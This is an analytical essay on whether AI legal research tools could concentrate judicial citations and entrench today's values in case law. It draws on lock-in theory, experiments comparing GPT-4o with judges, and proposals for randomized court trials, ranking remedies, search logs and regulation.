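The new database opened with about one case for every 27,000 judgments in the national online database, which holds more than 100 million. The selection is deliberately narrow. If judges in two provinces find the same reviewed case, two people with the same kind of dispute are more likely to get the same result. The court can also remove a case when the law changes, whereas a popularity ranking may keep showing it.

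The Supreme People's Court chooses the cases, so it is responsible for the narrowing in a way that no one is when thousands of clicks and citations cause it. But a mistake in a selected case can reach every court in the country. A lawyer challenging it would want judgments that decided the point differently, and these have become harder to find. Chinese courts put about 19.2 million judgments online in 2020 and only 5.1 million in 2023.

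## Could this lock the law into today's values?

Judges can recognize an invented case or an outdated statute as a mistake once someone points it out. The value judgments in a precedent, such as how much hardship a debtor should have to endure, are harder to correct because people who share them see nothing wrong. If AI tools keep leading judges to the same precedents, courts could go on applying the values behind them long after most people have abandoned those values.

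### Where the term comes from

Value lock-in occurs when the values of one period become very hard to revise later. The term comes from writing on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warned that a single value system could persist for an extremely long time. The main danger in the book is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can. Unlike a human ruler, such a system would not age or die. A government could use it to enforce a constitution and store copies of the system in several places.

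MacAskill has since called the term hard to define. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he notes that people in power may be free to change their values and still never do so. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that makes lock-in a matter of degree. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and any of them is very unlikely to adopt values from outside it.

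The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long life keeps values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he writes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Courts are also long-lived, and they have reversed their positions on segregation and many other subjects.

Legal lock-in would be much smaller than the lock-in MacAskill describes, affecting one country's case law for decades rather than a whole civilization for millennia.

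### A model with a tipping point

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a process closer to AI search. Developers train chatbots on what people believe, people learn from the chatbots, and developers then train new versions on what people believe now. The paper suggests that this loop could make some beliefs dominant and marginalize the alternatives.

In their mathematical model, each user repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with some random error, and also consults an AI adviser that combines everyone's views. Users treat the adviser's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become more confident. The adviser learns from their new confidence, and the process repeats. The result depends on one product:

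number of users × the AI's trust in users × users' trust in the AI

Trust is the weight one side gives to the other's stated confidence, where 1 means accepting it in full. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the true value. If it is above 1, the group counts its early errors so many times that new evidence can't outweigh them, and everyone becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 on both sides, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Doubling both trust levels raises it to 4.

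The threshold may be harder to reach than this suggests, because people tend to give less weight to each member of a large group. The model also assumes there is a true value to find, so it is a better guide to how judges could become overconfident about a fact than to which values they would adopt.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The copies held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, two of them about the US Supreme Court. They repeatedly consulted an authority that summarized all their opinions, and on every topic those opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that could have changed their opinions.

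The real-world data are mixed. They cover 837,989 conversations over a year on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and are not certain what caused the drops. Less variety can also be an early sign of lock-in without leading to it.

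### What a legal version would require

AI search can lock in values only if the decisions it favours reflect different values from the decisions it displaces. If two precedents are interchangeable, it makes no moral difference which one judges cite more often. The choice between *Brunner* and the Eighth Circuit's approach to student loans matters more, because it can affect how much hardship a debtor must show.

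For the law to be locked into today's values, judges would also have to stop seeing the alternatives. Dissents, rulings from other regions and old minority rules give judges something to build on when they want to change the law. A search tool could make these texts useless just by ranking them too low for judges to see.

Even then, the values would be locked in only if neither a legislature nor a higher court could easily replace the rule, or if those that could saw no reason to.

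### The pull of earlier decisions

Hathaway argues in *Path Dependence in the Law* that stare decisis, the doctrine that courts should stand by earlier decisions, already makes the law depend on its own history in several ways. Each decision makes it more likely that the next will take a particular form. Change comes in bursts, but the past limits it, much as evolution works on the species that already exist. The order in which courts consider competing rules can also affect which one survives.

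The order in which judges compare rules can determine which one survives. Suppose three judges must choose between rules X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the last Z, X, Y. If the first case puts X against Y, X wins two to one but loses to Z in the next case, so Z survives. If the first case puts Y against Z, Y wins but loses to X in the next case, so X survives. The judges and their views are the same in both sequences, but stare decisis ends up protecting a different rule. A search tool could influence the order by determining which alternatives judges hear about, and when.

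Precedent can also make change harder to notice. *The Path Dependence of the Law* explains that judges have less need to justify a decision when they see nothing new in the case. A tool that finds the closest match among millions of decisions could make even an unusual dispute look familiar.

AI could also narrow the arguments and language in judgments. *Resisting the Echo Chamber* (2026), a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, warns that a judge who starts from an AI draft becomes the editor of a judgment instead of its author. If many judges do this with the same few models, their reasoning may converge, and the common law could lose some of the variety it develops from.

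The column cites research in which essays by different language models used a smaller set of arguments than essays by people, which the researchers call "argument collapse". Other studies found that human essays collectively contained two to eight times as much creative content as AI essays. This evidence comes from essays, though, and judges have to answer the arguments the parties raise, which should preserve some variety.

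In another study described in the column, ChatGPT wrote more than 140,000 legal memos and tended to recommend prosecution, even when the prompt took the defence's side, the evidence was minimal or there were clear constitutional violations. Judges who adopted drafts with this tendency could make the law harsher without anyone having argued that it should be.

Slaw's columnist accepts that some conformity in judgments is good but wants it to come from the legal community's values rather than a model's defaults.

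### An AI judge and 31 human ones

Language models may also follow precedent more closely than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students.

Participants decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A senior officer had supported an army that committed atrocities. The question was whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that the officer had aimed his help at the crimes themselves. Some participants received a precedent that required this proof, which supported reversing the conviction. The others received one that did not require it, which supported upholding it. Both precedents were persuasive, not binding.

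Posner and Saran also varied the defendant's character, which was meant to be legally irrelevant. In one version he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. They gave the case to GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four combinations.

| Who decided | Upheld the conviction when precedent supported it | Upheld the conviction when precedent supported reversal |
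|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |

The change in precedent moved GPT-4o's decisions 22 points in the expected direction and the students' 32 points. The judges' decisions moved 21 points the other way, although this could be chance because the group was so small. The defendant's character had no clear effect on GPT-4o, but it affected the judges. When precedent supported conviction, every judge upheld the conviction if the defendant was unrepentant, but 40% did if the defendant was remorseful.

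GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when precedent pointed to reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that the model generally tends to uphold lower courts, perhaps because most real appeals fail. Such a tendency would favour existing results even where precedent pointed the other way.

Instructions did not easily change GPT-4o's approach. When the researchers asked it to decide as a legal realist, who considers morality and practical consequences as well as formal rules, it still upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the precedent.

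GPT-4o is now old and received only summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the full texts were too long for it. But 12 of 14 further tests with other models or settings also produced decisions closer to the students' than to the judges'. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a dispute about which state's law should apply to a car accident. GPT-5 made no errors, while the 61 federal judges who had faced the same problem reached the legally correct result significantly less often.

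Whether this makes AI a better judge depends on what judges are supposed to do. Posner and Saran argue that the freedom to depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome can be a strength, and they consider GPT-4o's resemblance to students a weakness.

A model that follows whatever precedent it receives can help lock in an old rule by applying it faithfully, but it will also apply a new rule as soon as a high court announces it. The greater risk is that lower-court judges would stop criticizing old rules or finding ways around them, which would give higher courts fewer reasons to reconsider those rules.

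### Who can still change the rule

Legislatures can change the law however search tools rank precedents. A new statute can replace a rule that thousands of judgments repeat, and American judges' citations have shifted after major statutes.

Legislatures have less power to override constitutional rules. In 1968 Congress passed a statute meant to replace the *Miranda* rule on police interrogation. In *Dickerson* (2000), the US Supreme Court refused to apply it because *Miranda* rested on the Constitution. The Court also relied on stare decisis and left open whether it would have adopted the rule if the question had been new. Legislatures may also ignore a bad rule that affects only people with little political influence.

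High courts can overrule themselves. Fallon (2001) cites the US Supreme Court's description of stare decisis as a "principle of policy", which allows the Court to abandon a precedent. Hathaway goes further, suggesting that courts consider relaxing the doctrine where path dependence is especially harmful.

Concentrating citations on a few decisions could even make overruling easier. If every court relies on one famous decision, critics know what to attack, and a single ruling can change the law in all of them. A rule that rests on hundreds of little-known decisions is harder to overturn because no single decision is the obvious one to challenge.

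Stability also has value, because precedent makes the law predictable and restrains judges with unusual preferences. MacAskill notes that the US Constitution has preserved some of its authors' liberal values, in modified form, to the present day. A country may want some values to be hard to change, so their persistence alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

### Could cheaper lawsuits speed up the law?

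AI might make the law change faster by bringing more disputes to court. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes this argument in *Hyperlaw* (2026). The argument first appeared in *AI and the law* (2024). He is not the Thompson who led the Irish Wikipedia trial.

Thompson expects AI to make both contracts and lawsuits cheaper. Cheaper drafting lets people cover more possible problems in a contract, which leaves less to argue about later and reduces the demand for courts (the contracting effect). Cheaper lawsuits increase that demand, because people have less reason to pay for a detailed contract or to settle (the litigation effect).

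Suppose the buyer of a used van sues the seller for $10,000. The buyer expects a 70% chance of winning, the seller expects the buyer to have a 50% chance, and a trial would cost each of them $2,000. The buyer will accept $5,000 or more, and the seller will pay up to $7,000, so they can settle. If AI reduces the cost of a trial to $500 each, the buyer will accept no less than $6,500 and the seller will pay no more than $5,500, so they go to trial.

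The settlement fails only because the two sides disagree about the buyer's chances. AI tools that gave both sides similar predictions could allow some of these cases to settle.

Thompson expects legal change to speed up most clearly in tort law, which deals with harms such as accidents and defamation, because the people involved usually have no contract. Tort law has changed with technology before. Industrial accidents led courts to move from strict liability, where a business pays for any harm it causes, to negligence, where it pays only if it was careless. Complex consumer goods later led them back towards strict liability for defective products. These shifts took decades, but Thompson thinks the law could adjust to driverless cars in ten years or less. In contract and property law, the two effects work in opposite directions and the result is uncertain.

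More cases give courts more chances to revise a precedent, but the number of revisions also depends on how often courts choose to make them. If courts revise a precedent in 1% of cases, 1,000 cases produce 10 revisions and 1,500 produce 15. If AI tools made judges half as likely to revise a precedent, the 1,500 cases would produce only seven or eight revisions.

The extra judgments also won't necessarily add variety, since they may repeat the same AI summary. Many would come from trial courts, whose decisions generally don't bind other judges, so the law would change only if some of the losing parties appealed. Thompson acknowledges that overloaded courts might raise filing fees or make it harder to sue, which would remove some of the cases that could have changed the law.

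### Narrow citations, slow change and fixed values

Concerns about lock-in often run together three outcomes that can occur separately.

| Outcome | What it means | How it could occur alone |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower citation | A few decisions receive a larger share of citations | Every court cites a new ruling that has just changed the law |
| Slower doctrinal change | Courts revise legal rules less often | Judges cite thousands of different decisions that apply the same rule |
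| Entrenched values | Later generations can't easily replace the values behind the law | Courts keep refining the details of a rule that nobody is able to remove |

A low score on the disruption index, for example, may simply mean that a rule works and that the public still agrees with it.

Values can also change while the citations and the wording of the rule stay the same. Bankruptcy judges could keep citing *Brunner* for decades while becoming more generous about what counts as a minimal standard of living. A citation count would show no change even though judges were cancelling many more debtors' loans.

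To show that AI search had entrenched today's values, researchers would need evidence from outside the citation network. They would have to find rules that many people now reject, then show that reform had become less likely because judges, lawyers or legislators no longer came across the alternatives. Proof that AI had narrowed citations would only be a reason to look for such cases.

### How a tribunal reversed its own rule

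*Judge AI* uses precedents from a real reversal. In *Vasiljević* (2004), the appeals chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated specific direction as part of aiding and abetting. In February 2013, it relied on that requirement to overturn the conviction of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's most senior officer, who had supported Bosnian Serb forces. Eleven months later, in *Šainović*, the chamber rejected the requirement. The dispute was about values as well as wording, because it concerned how far people who support a war from a distance should answer for crimes committed with their help.

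The reversal was possible partly because the chamber could depart from its own decisions for good reason. A new case also raised the question while the dispute was still fresh, and it went to a different panel, with Judge Liu Daqun, who had dissented in *Perišić*, presiding.

The opposing view was easy to find, too. The chamber had said in a 2009 judgment that specific direction was not an essential element, and prosecutors had a strong incentive to cite it. A tool that summarized the law in mid-2013 as "specific direction is required" would have left out both that judgment and Liu's dissent. The chamber could still have reversed itself, but only if the lawyers or judges had looked beyond the summary.

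Few other rules depended on specific direction, which made it easier to remove. Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for change depends heavily on how many other parts of the law rely on a rule. If an AI tool helps a doubtful rule spread into contracts, insurance and later judgments before anyone challenges it, a court that later rejects the rule's values will have much more to undo.

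## How can courts detect the loop and weaken it?

A court system has the best chance of reversing a harmful narrowing in the range of precedents judges cite if it notices the change early. National citation totals won't reveal the narrowing, because citations were already concentrated before AI and shift for many reasons unrelated to it. A court system can get better evidence by controlling when each court receives a new tool.

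### A staggered introduction

Suppose a country wants to give all 60 of its trial courts an AI research tool. It draws lots to set the order, then switches the tool on in 15 more courts every six months. Until the last group joins, some courts have the tool while similar courts are still waiting. Researchers would compare how citations change in the two groups, as in the Irish Wikipedia trial.

The lottery matters because courts that adopt AI early may differ from the rest. The Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states already use Learned Hand, an AI product made only for courts, according to LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on why courts are the next frontier* (2026). Comparing them with other courts would be easy, but they may have bigger backlogs or judges who are more enthusiastic about AI. Federal judges also decide for themselves whether to allow AI. *An AI Playground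 for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that about 20% of surveyed judges prohibit it in chambers and another 18% discourage it.

Researchers would track the top-decile share, the median age of cited decisions and the share of citations absent from the parties' briefs. The last measure helps identify the cause. Lawyers will keep using their own AI tools during the study, which affects the citations in their briefs, but a tool in chambers should mainly affect the citations that judges and clerks find themselves. If concentration rises only among citations absent from the briefs, the new tool in chambers is the likely cause.

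The age of cited decisions is harder to interpret. A tool that favours famous decisions could make citations older, while one that boosts recent decisions could make them newer and still lead judges to the same few cases.

The comparison also has to use equal numbers of citations from each court, because small samples look more concentrated by chance. Researchers should separately analyse the citations where another decision would have served equally well. They should not exclude all binding precedents, since the Irish judges chose among binding decisions too.

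To test whether new citations feed into the next ranking, the study needs another random assignment. Half of the courts would use a ranking that updates its citation counts daily, and the other half would use one with counts fixed at the launch date. Both groups would still see current warnings about overruled decisions. If there is a feedback loop, the leading decisions should widen their lead faster in the courts with daily updates.

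The tool could also randomize the order of two decisions that state the same rule and match a query equally well. Suppose judges who cite one of the pair choose decision A 60% of the time when it appears first and 40% when it appears second. The 20-point gap estimates the share of choices that follow the display, which is *L* in the two-decision model. If *L* is 0.2 and independent research is evenly split, the leader's share in that model settles at no more than 60%.

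### What else could move the numbers

Courts could mistake the effects of rising self-represented litigation for the feedback loop. *The New Pro Se* found that people without lawyers brought 11.33% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoner petitions, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. By the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 22.30%. Complaints with signs of AI drafting contained more citations than others and were dismissed more often (61.1% compared with 53.6%).

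Orders dismissing weak complaints often cite the same few decisions about what a complaint must contain. Suppose a fixed list of leading decisions receives 50% of citations in self-represented cases and 35% in other cases. If both kinds of case produce equally many citations, the rise in the self-represented share of cases from 11.33% to 16.94% would increase the listed decisions' share of all citations from 36.7% to 37.5%, even if no judge changed how they research.

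Self-represented cases could also distort the comparison with briefs in either direction, because some people without lawyers cite almost no precedents while AI-drafted complaints cite many. Random ordering should spread these cases fairly evenly across the two groups of courts, but researchers would still need to analyse them separately because AI-drafted complaints cluster in certain regions.

New statutes and high-court rulings can also concentrate citations quickly, but they should affect both groups of courts unless the dispute is local. A vendor might change its ranking formula during the study, so researchers need a record of every update. Judges in the waiting courts may already use ChatGPT or Westlaw's AI features, and they may cite judgments from courts that have the new tool. Either would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

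### Results that would count against the loop

To reject the loop, the estimate would have to be precise enough to rule out a rise that matters, such as two percentage points in the top-decile share over three years. A finding of "no significant difference" would not be enough, because a small or short study can miss a real effect. Every court would have the tool after eighteen months, so the comparison between frozen and updated counts would have to continue past that point.

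If citation concentration jumped when the tool arrived but then grew no faster with updated citation counts than with frozen ones, the tool would have changed citations without creating a loop. If the order of equivalent decisions made no difference to which one judges cited, the loop's third link would be missing, at least for ranking. Concentration could also fall, which would mean the tool was broadening the range of precedents judges cite.

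### Changing what comes first

Designers can reduce popularity bias by limiting how much credit a decision gets for citations. In the toy formula from the beginning, a famous decision with 1,999 citations scored 0.97 and a closer match with nine citations scored 0.90. If the formula stops counting at 99 citations, both decisions score 0.90, and the tool can put the closer match first.

Ignoring citation counts may reduce accuracy only slightly, since the best search setting in the American tests ignored them, and using them in the European tests made the top results worse. However, a decision's popularity can still affect its ranking through the passages in which later cases describe it. To limit this effect, a system could score each decision by its best-matching passage instead of adding up the scores of all its passages. A decision with 200 such passages would still have more chances of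 a good match, but its advantage would be smaller.

Another option is to reserve places for relevant but little-cited decisions, such as two of the first ten results for decisions with fewer than ten citations. This would give new decisions some of the early attention they need, but it would make the results less relevant overall. If the ordinary ninth and tenth results are useful half the time and the reserved ones 35% of the time, each search loses an average of 0.3 useful results. Reserved places at the bottom of a page may also have no effect if judges stop reading after the third result.

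Neither remedy appears to have had a trial in a working court, so their effect on citations is unknown.

Varying search results can also do harm. A tool should never move a binding decision down the list to make room for an obscure persuasive one. If it randomly showed judges different rules, two people with identical benefit claims could get different results because of a search setting. Randomizing is safer among decisions that state the same rule. Where courts have adopted competing rules, every judge should see all of them.

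### Showing the other side and the source

A search tool can make competing rules visible by running a second search for decisions that reject the first answer and showing them beside the decisions that support it. France's conflict-detection software does something similar for a whole court.

The tool should search for contrary authority without waiting for a request, because a judge who has already decided may only want support. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a study of a Chinese court where judges reached a decision first and then asked a language model to justify it. The wording of a question can also mislead a model. Ho and Martin asked a model a question that misstated the holding of a US Supreme Court case, and the model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it. A request for contrary authority could similarly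 lead a model to read a decision too broadly and present it as conflicting.

Showing opposing precedents side by side can create a false balance. If 40 courts have adopted one rule and a single trial court has rejected it, two equal columns make the split look even. Adding the number of courts on each side fixes that but encourages judges to count decisions instead of weighing reasons. Showing how many of the 40 courts analysed the question themselves would help more.

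To address outdated law, an AI search tool can put citator warnings inside its summaries. The tool would attach each warning to the sentence that relies on the doubtful decision, so readers would see it without opening another page. This would weaken one harmful part of the loop, because overruled decisions often have many citations. However, the warnings would raise false alarms where a later court rejected only one of a decision's several points. A cautious clerk might also prefer a famous decision with a long list of approvals to an obscure one with no record of later treatment.

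If a search tool links its summary of a decision to the exact passage, a judge can compare the summary with the court's own words in seconds and more easily catch a misdescription. These links are easy to add where courts number their paragraphs. But they don't change which decisions appear in the search results, and a reader who jumps straight to one paragraph may miss facts elsewhere in the decision that limit how far it applies.

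### Comparing more than one answer

Someone who sees only one answer from a model may not realize how easily it could have given another. Nielsen and colleagues demonstrate this with *Snell*, a 2024 appeal about whether an insurance policy's coverage of "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to ChatGPT and Google's Bard and printed their answers in an appendix to his separate opinion. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini about three months before the court ruled.

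In March 2025, the researchers asked two models the trampoline question ten times each. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no all ten times. The researchers used ChainForge, a free program that sends a question to several models, repeats it as often as the user wants and saves every answer with its question.

Nielsen and colleagues suggest that an interface for judges could show several answers side by side and highlight the citations that differ. A judge would then see when one answer relied on a decision that the others left out. But the experiment concerned the meaning of a word and didn't test whether such a display leads judges to cite more widely. They also warn that agreement between answers doesn't make them correct, and they suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, where it may be most likely to fail.

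A second tool provides a stronger check if it searches in a different way. Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's AI survey tool and Claude Fable 5 about open-meetings laws in ten states. For Pennsylvania, Westlaw's tool analysed a pension-funding statute instead of the open-meetings law, which Claude found. Claude made mistakes too, but its answers were more complete and accurate for at least seven of the ten states. A judge who had run both would have noticed the mismatch. The test covered statutes, so it doesn't show how far the tools would differ on precedents.

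Using two products is a weaker check if they run different language models on the same search results. In the citation experiment, mixing models removed less than half of the excess concentration. A court that pays for a second tool should therefore ask how it finds decisions as well as which model writes the answer. The judge also needs time to compare the results, which may limit this remedy to questions where the law leaves a real choice.

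### What automatic citation checking can do

In 2026, Princeton CITP tested automatic citation checking with LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 excerpts, most of them from federal appeal briefs written before AI drafting became common. The researchers inserted five kinds of citation error. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, caught 82.8% of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web, nearly 20 percentage points more than when it could not.

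| Error | Share caught by GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Page numbers were a problem because free databases often leave out the official page breaks. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes by human lawyers in the original briefs, including a wrong volume number for a real case.

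These percentages don't count false alarms, which could use up much of the time saved. The briefs in the 2017 study of federal appeals cited about 72 cases per appeal. A checker that wrongly flagged 5% of correct citations would raise three or four false alarms in each appeal.

Checking could remove many errors before they enter a judgment, but it doesn't widen the set of cases that judges find. If an AI answer cites six famous decisions, a perfect checker confirms all six but doesn't look for a seventh that the search missed. Checking might narrow citations slightly, because obscure decisions are more likely to be missing from free databases, and a clerk may drop a citation that the software can't confirm. Princeton CITP recommends free public access to all court opinions in their official form, which would reduce that risk and give retrieval tools more decisions to find.

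### Search records and a place to test

Auditors can't tell whether a tool narrowed a judge's reading unless they know what it displayed. A useful record would contain the question, the model version, the results in order, the decisions someone opened and the citations in the final judgment. It should also include any searches the AI system ran on its own.

Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to analyse public comments on a set of environmental rules. It took 18 minutes to search a docket of 88,800 comments and write a memo with quotations and precise references. The log showed that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. A judge who read the memo without the log would not have known how much it might have missed.

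Search records also reveal how judges think before they decide. Ho and Martin warn that an AI company appearing in court could adjust its strategy if it had access to the judge's past prompts. The court should therefore store the records itself and forbid the vendor from keeping them. Auditors could use data from many chambers, with judges' names removed, once the cases have ended. This data would be enough to measure concentration but not to investigate an individual judge.

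Ho and Martin also propose an AI "playground" run by the judiciary. Judges and staff would put the same question to several leading models, inspect the sources and compare the answers with conventional research. The playground would start with public records only. Contracts would ban training on judges' prompts and require notice of important model changes. Ho and Martin also want to limit vendors' ability to give judges a special version of the product, as Uber once did to regulators by showing them a fake map with cars that never came.

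The cost would be modest. Stanford runs a similar site for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, one part-time employee and some contractors, and pays tens of thousands of dollars a month for the models. South Korea's Supreme Court spent more than $7 million developing its own model.

American state courts already have a smaller version. The National Center for State Courts, which supports state judiciaries, announced its private testing environment in *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025). The environment's main tool uses ChatGPT, so it allows less comparison between models than Ho and Martin want.

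Courts could also use a test site to detect popularity bias before it affects any judgment. Staff would put the same fifty legal questions to every new version of a tool, then record how many different decisions it cited and how often courts had already cited them. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the mix of lawsuits couldn't explain a sudden fall in variety after an update, and courts would have reason to question the vendor.

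### What the rules require

The current rule closest to this problem is a clause on feedback loops in the European Union's AI Act. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then get a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly.

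Many search tools will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a tool that searches by keyword or area of law as a search engine. Even a national case-law database with plain-language search and AI summaries would be exempt, because its work counts as a narrow procedural task under the draft. A tool becomes high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply. Tools for lawyers are outside the category, although lawyers' briefs supply many of the citations that judges use.

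This division is a poor fit for the feedback loop because a plain search engine can rank by citation count and influence thousands of judgments without analysing the facts of a case. The Commission published the draft for consultation, so the division may change in the final version.

Even for high-risk tools, the duty on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after release, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers of these systems must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A tool whose citation counts update every night but whose language model never changes may not "continue to learn" in this sense. It is also unclear whether a preference for famous decisions would count as bias, and the clause sets no measure of concentration.

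In Brazil, the National Council of Justice (CNJ) adopted Resolution 615/2025 to guide how courts develop, use and govern AI. The CNJ can't tell judges how to decide a case, but Ramos argues in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre inteligência artificial* that its rules still affect their reasoning. The CNJ's guidance on gender bias, for example, began as a recommendation in 2022 and became binding in 2023. In 2025, the CNJ censured a judge who had not intervened when a prosecutor made misogynistic remarks, citing his failure to follow the guidance. Ramos calls the result "guided free conviction". If the CNJ required courts to search for contrary rulings, most judges would probably comply. But the CNJ could narrow their research just as effectively by promoting one tool or one list of approved precedents.

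UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts set out general principles such as human oversight and transparency. They are voluntary, so they can't compel a vendor to disclose its ranking formula.

The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance in July 2025. Ho and Martin report that it covers the use, purchase and security of AI tools and cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions. The guidance isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it calls for courts to monitor which precedents the tools display.
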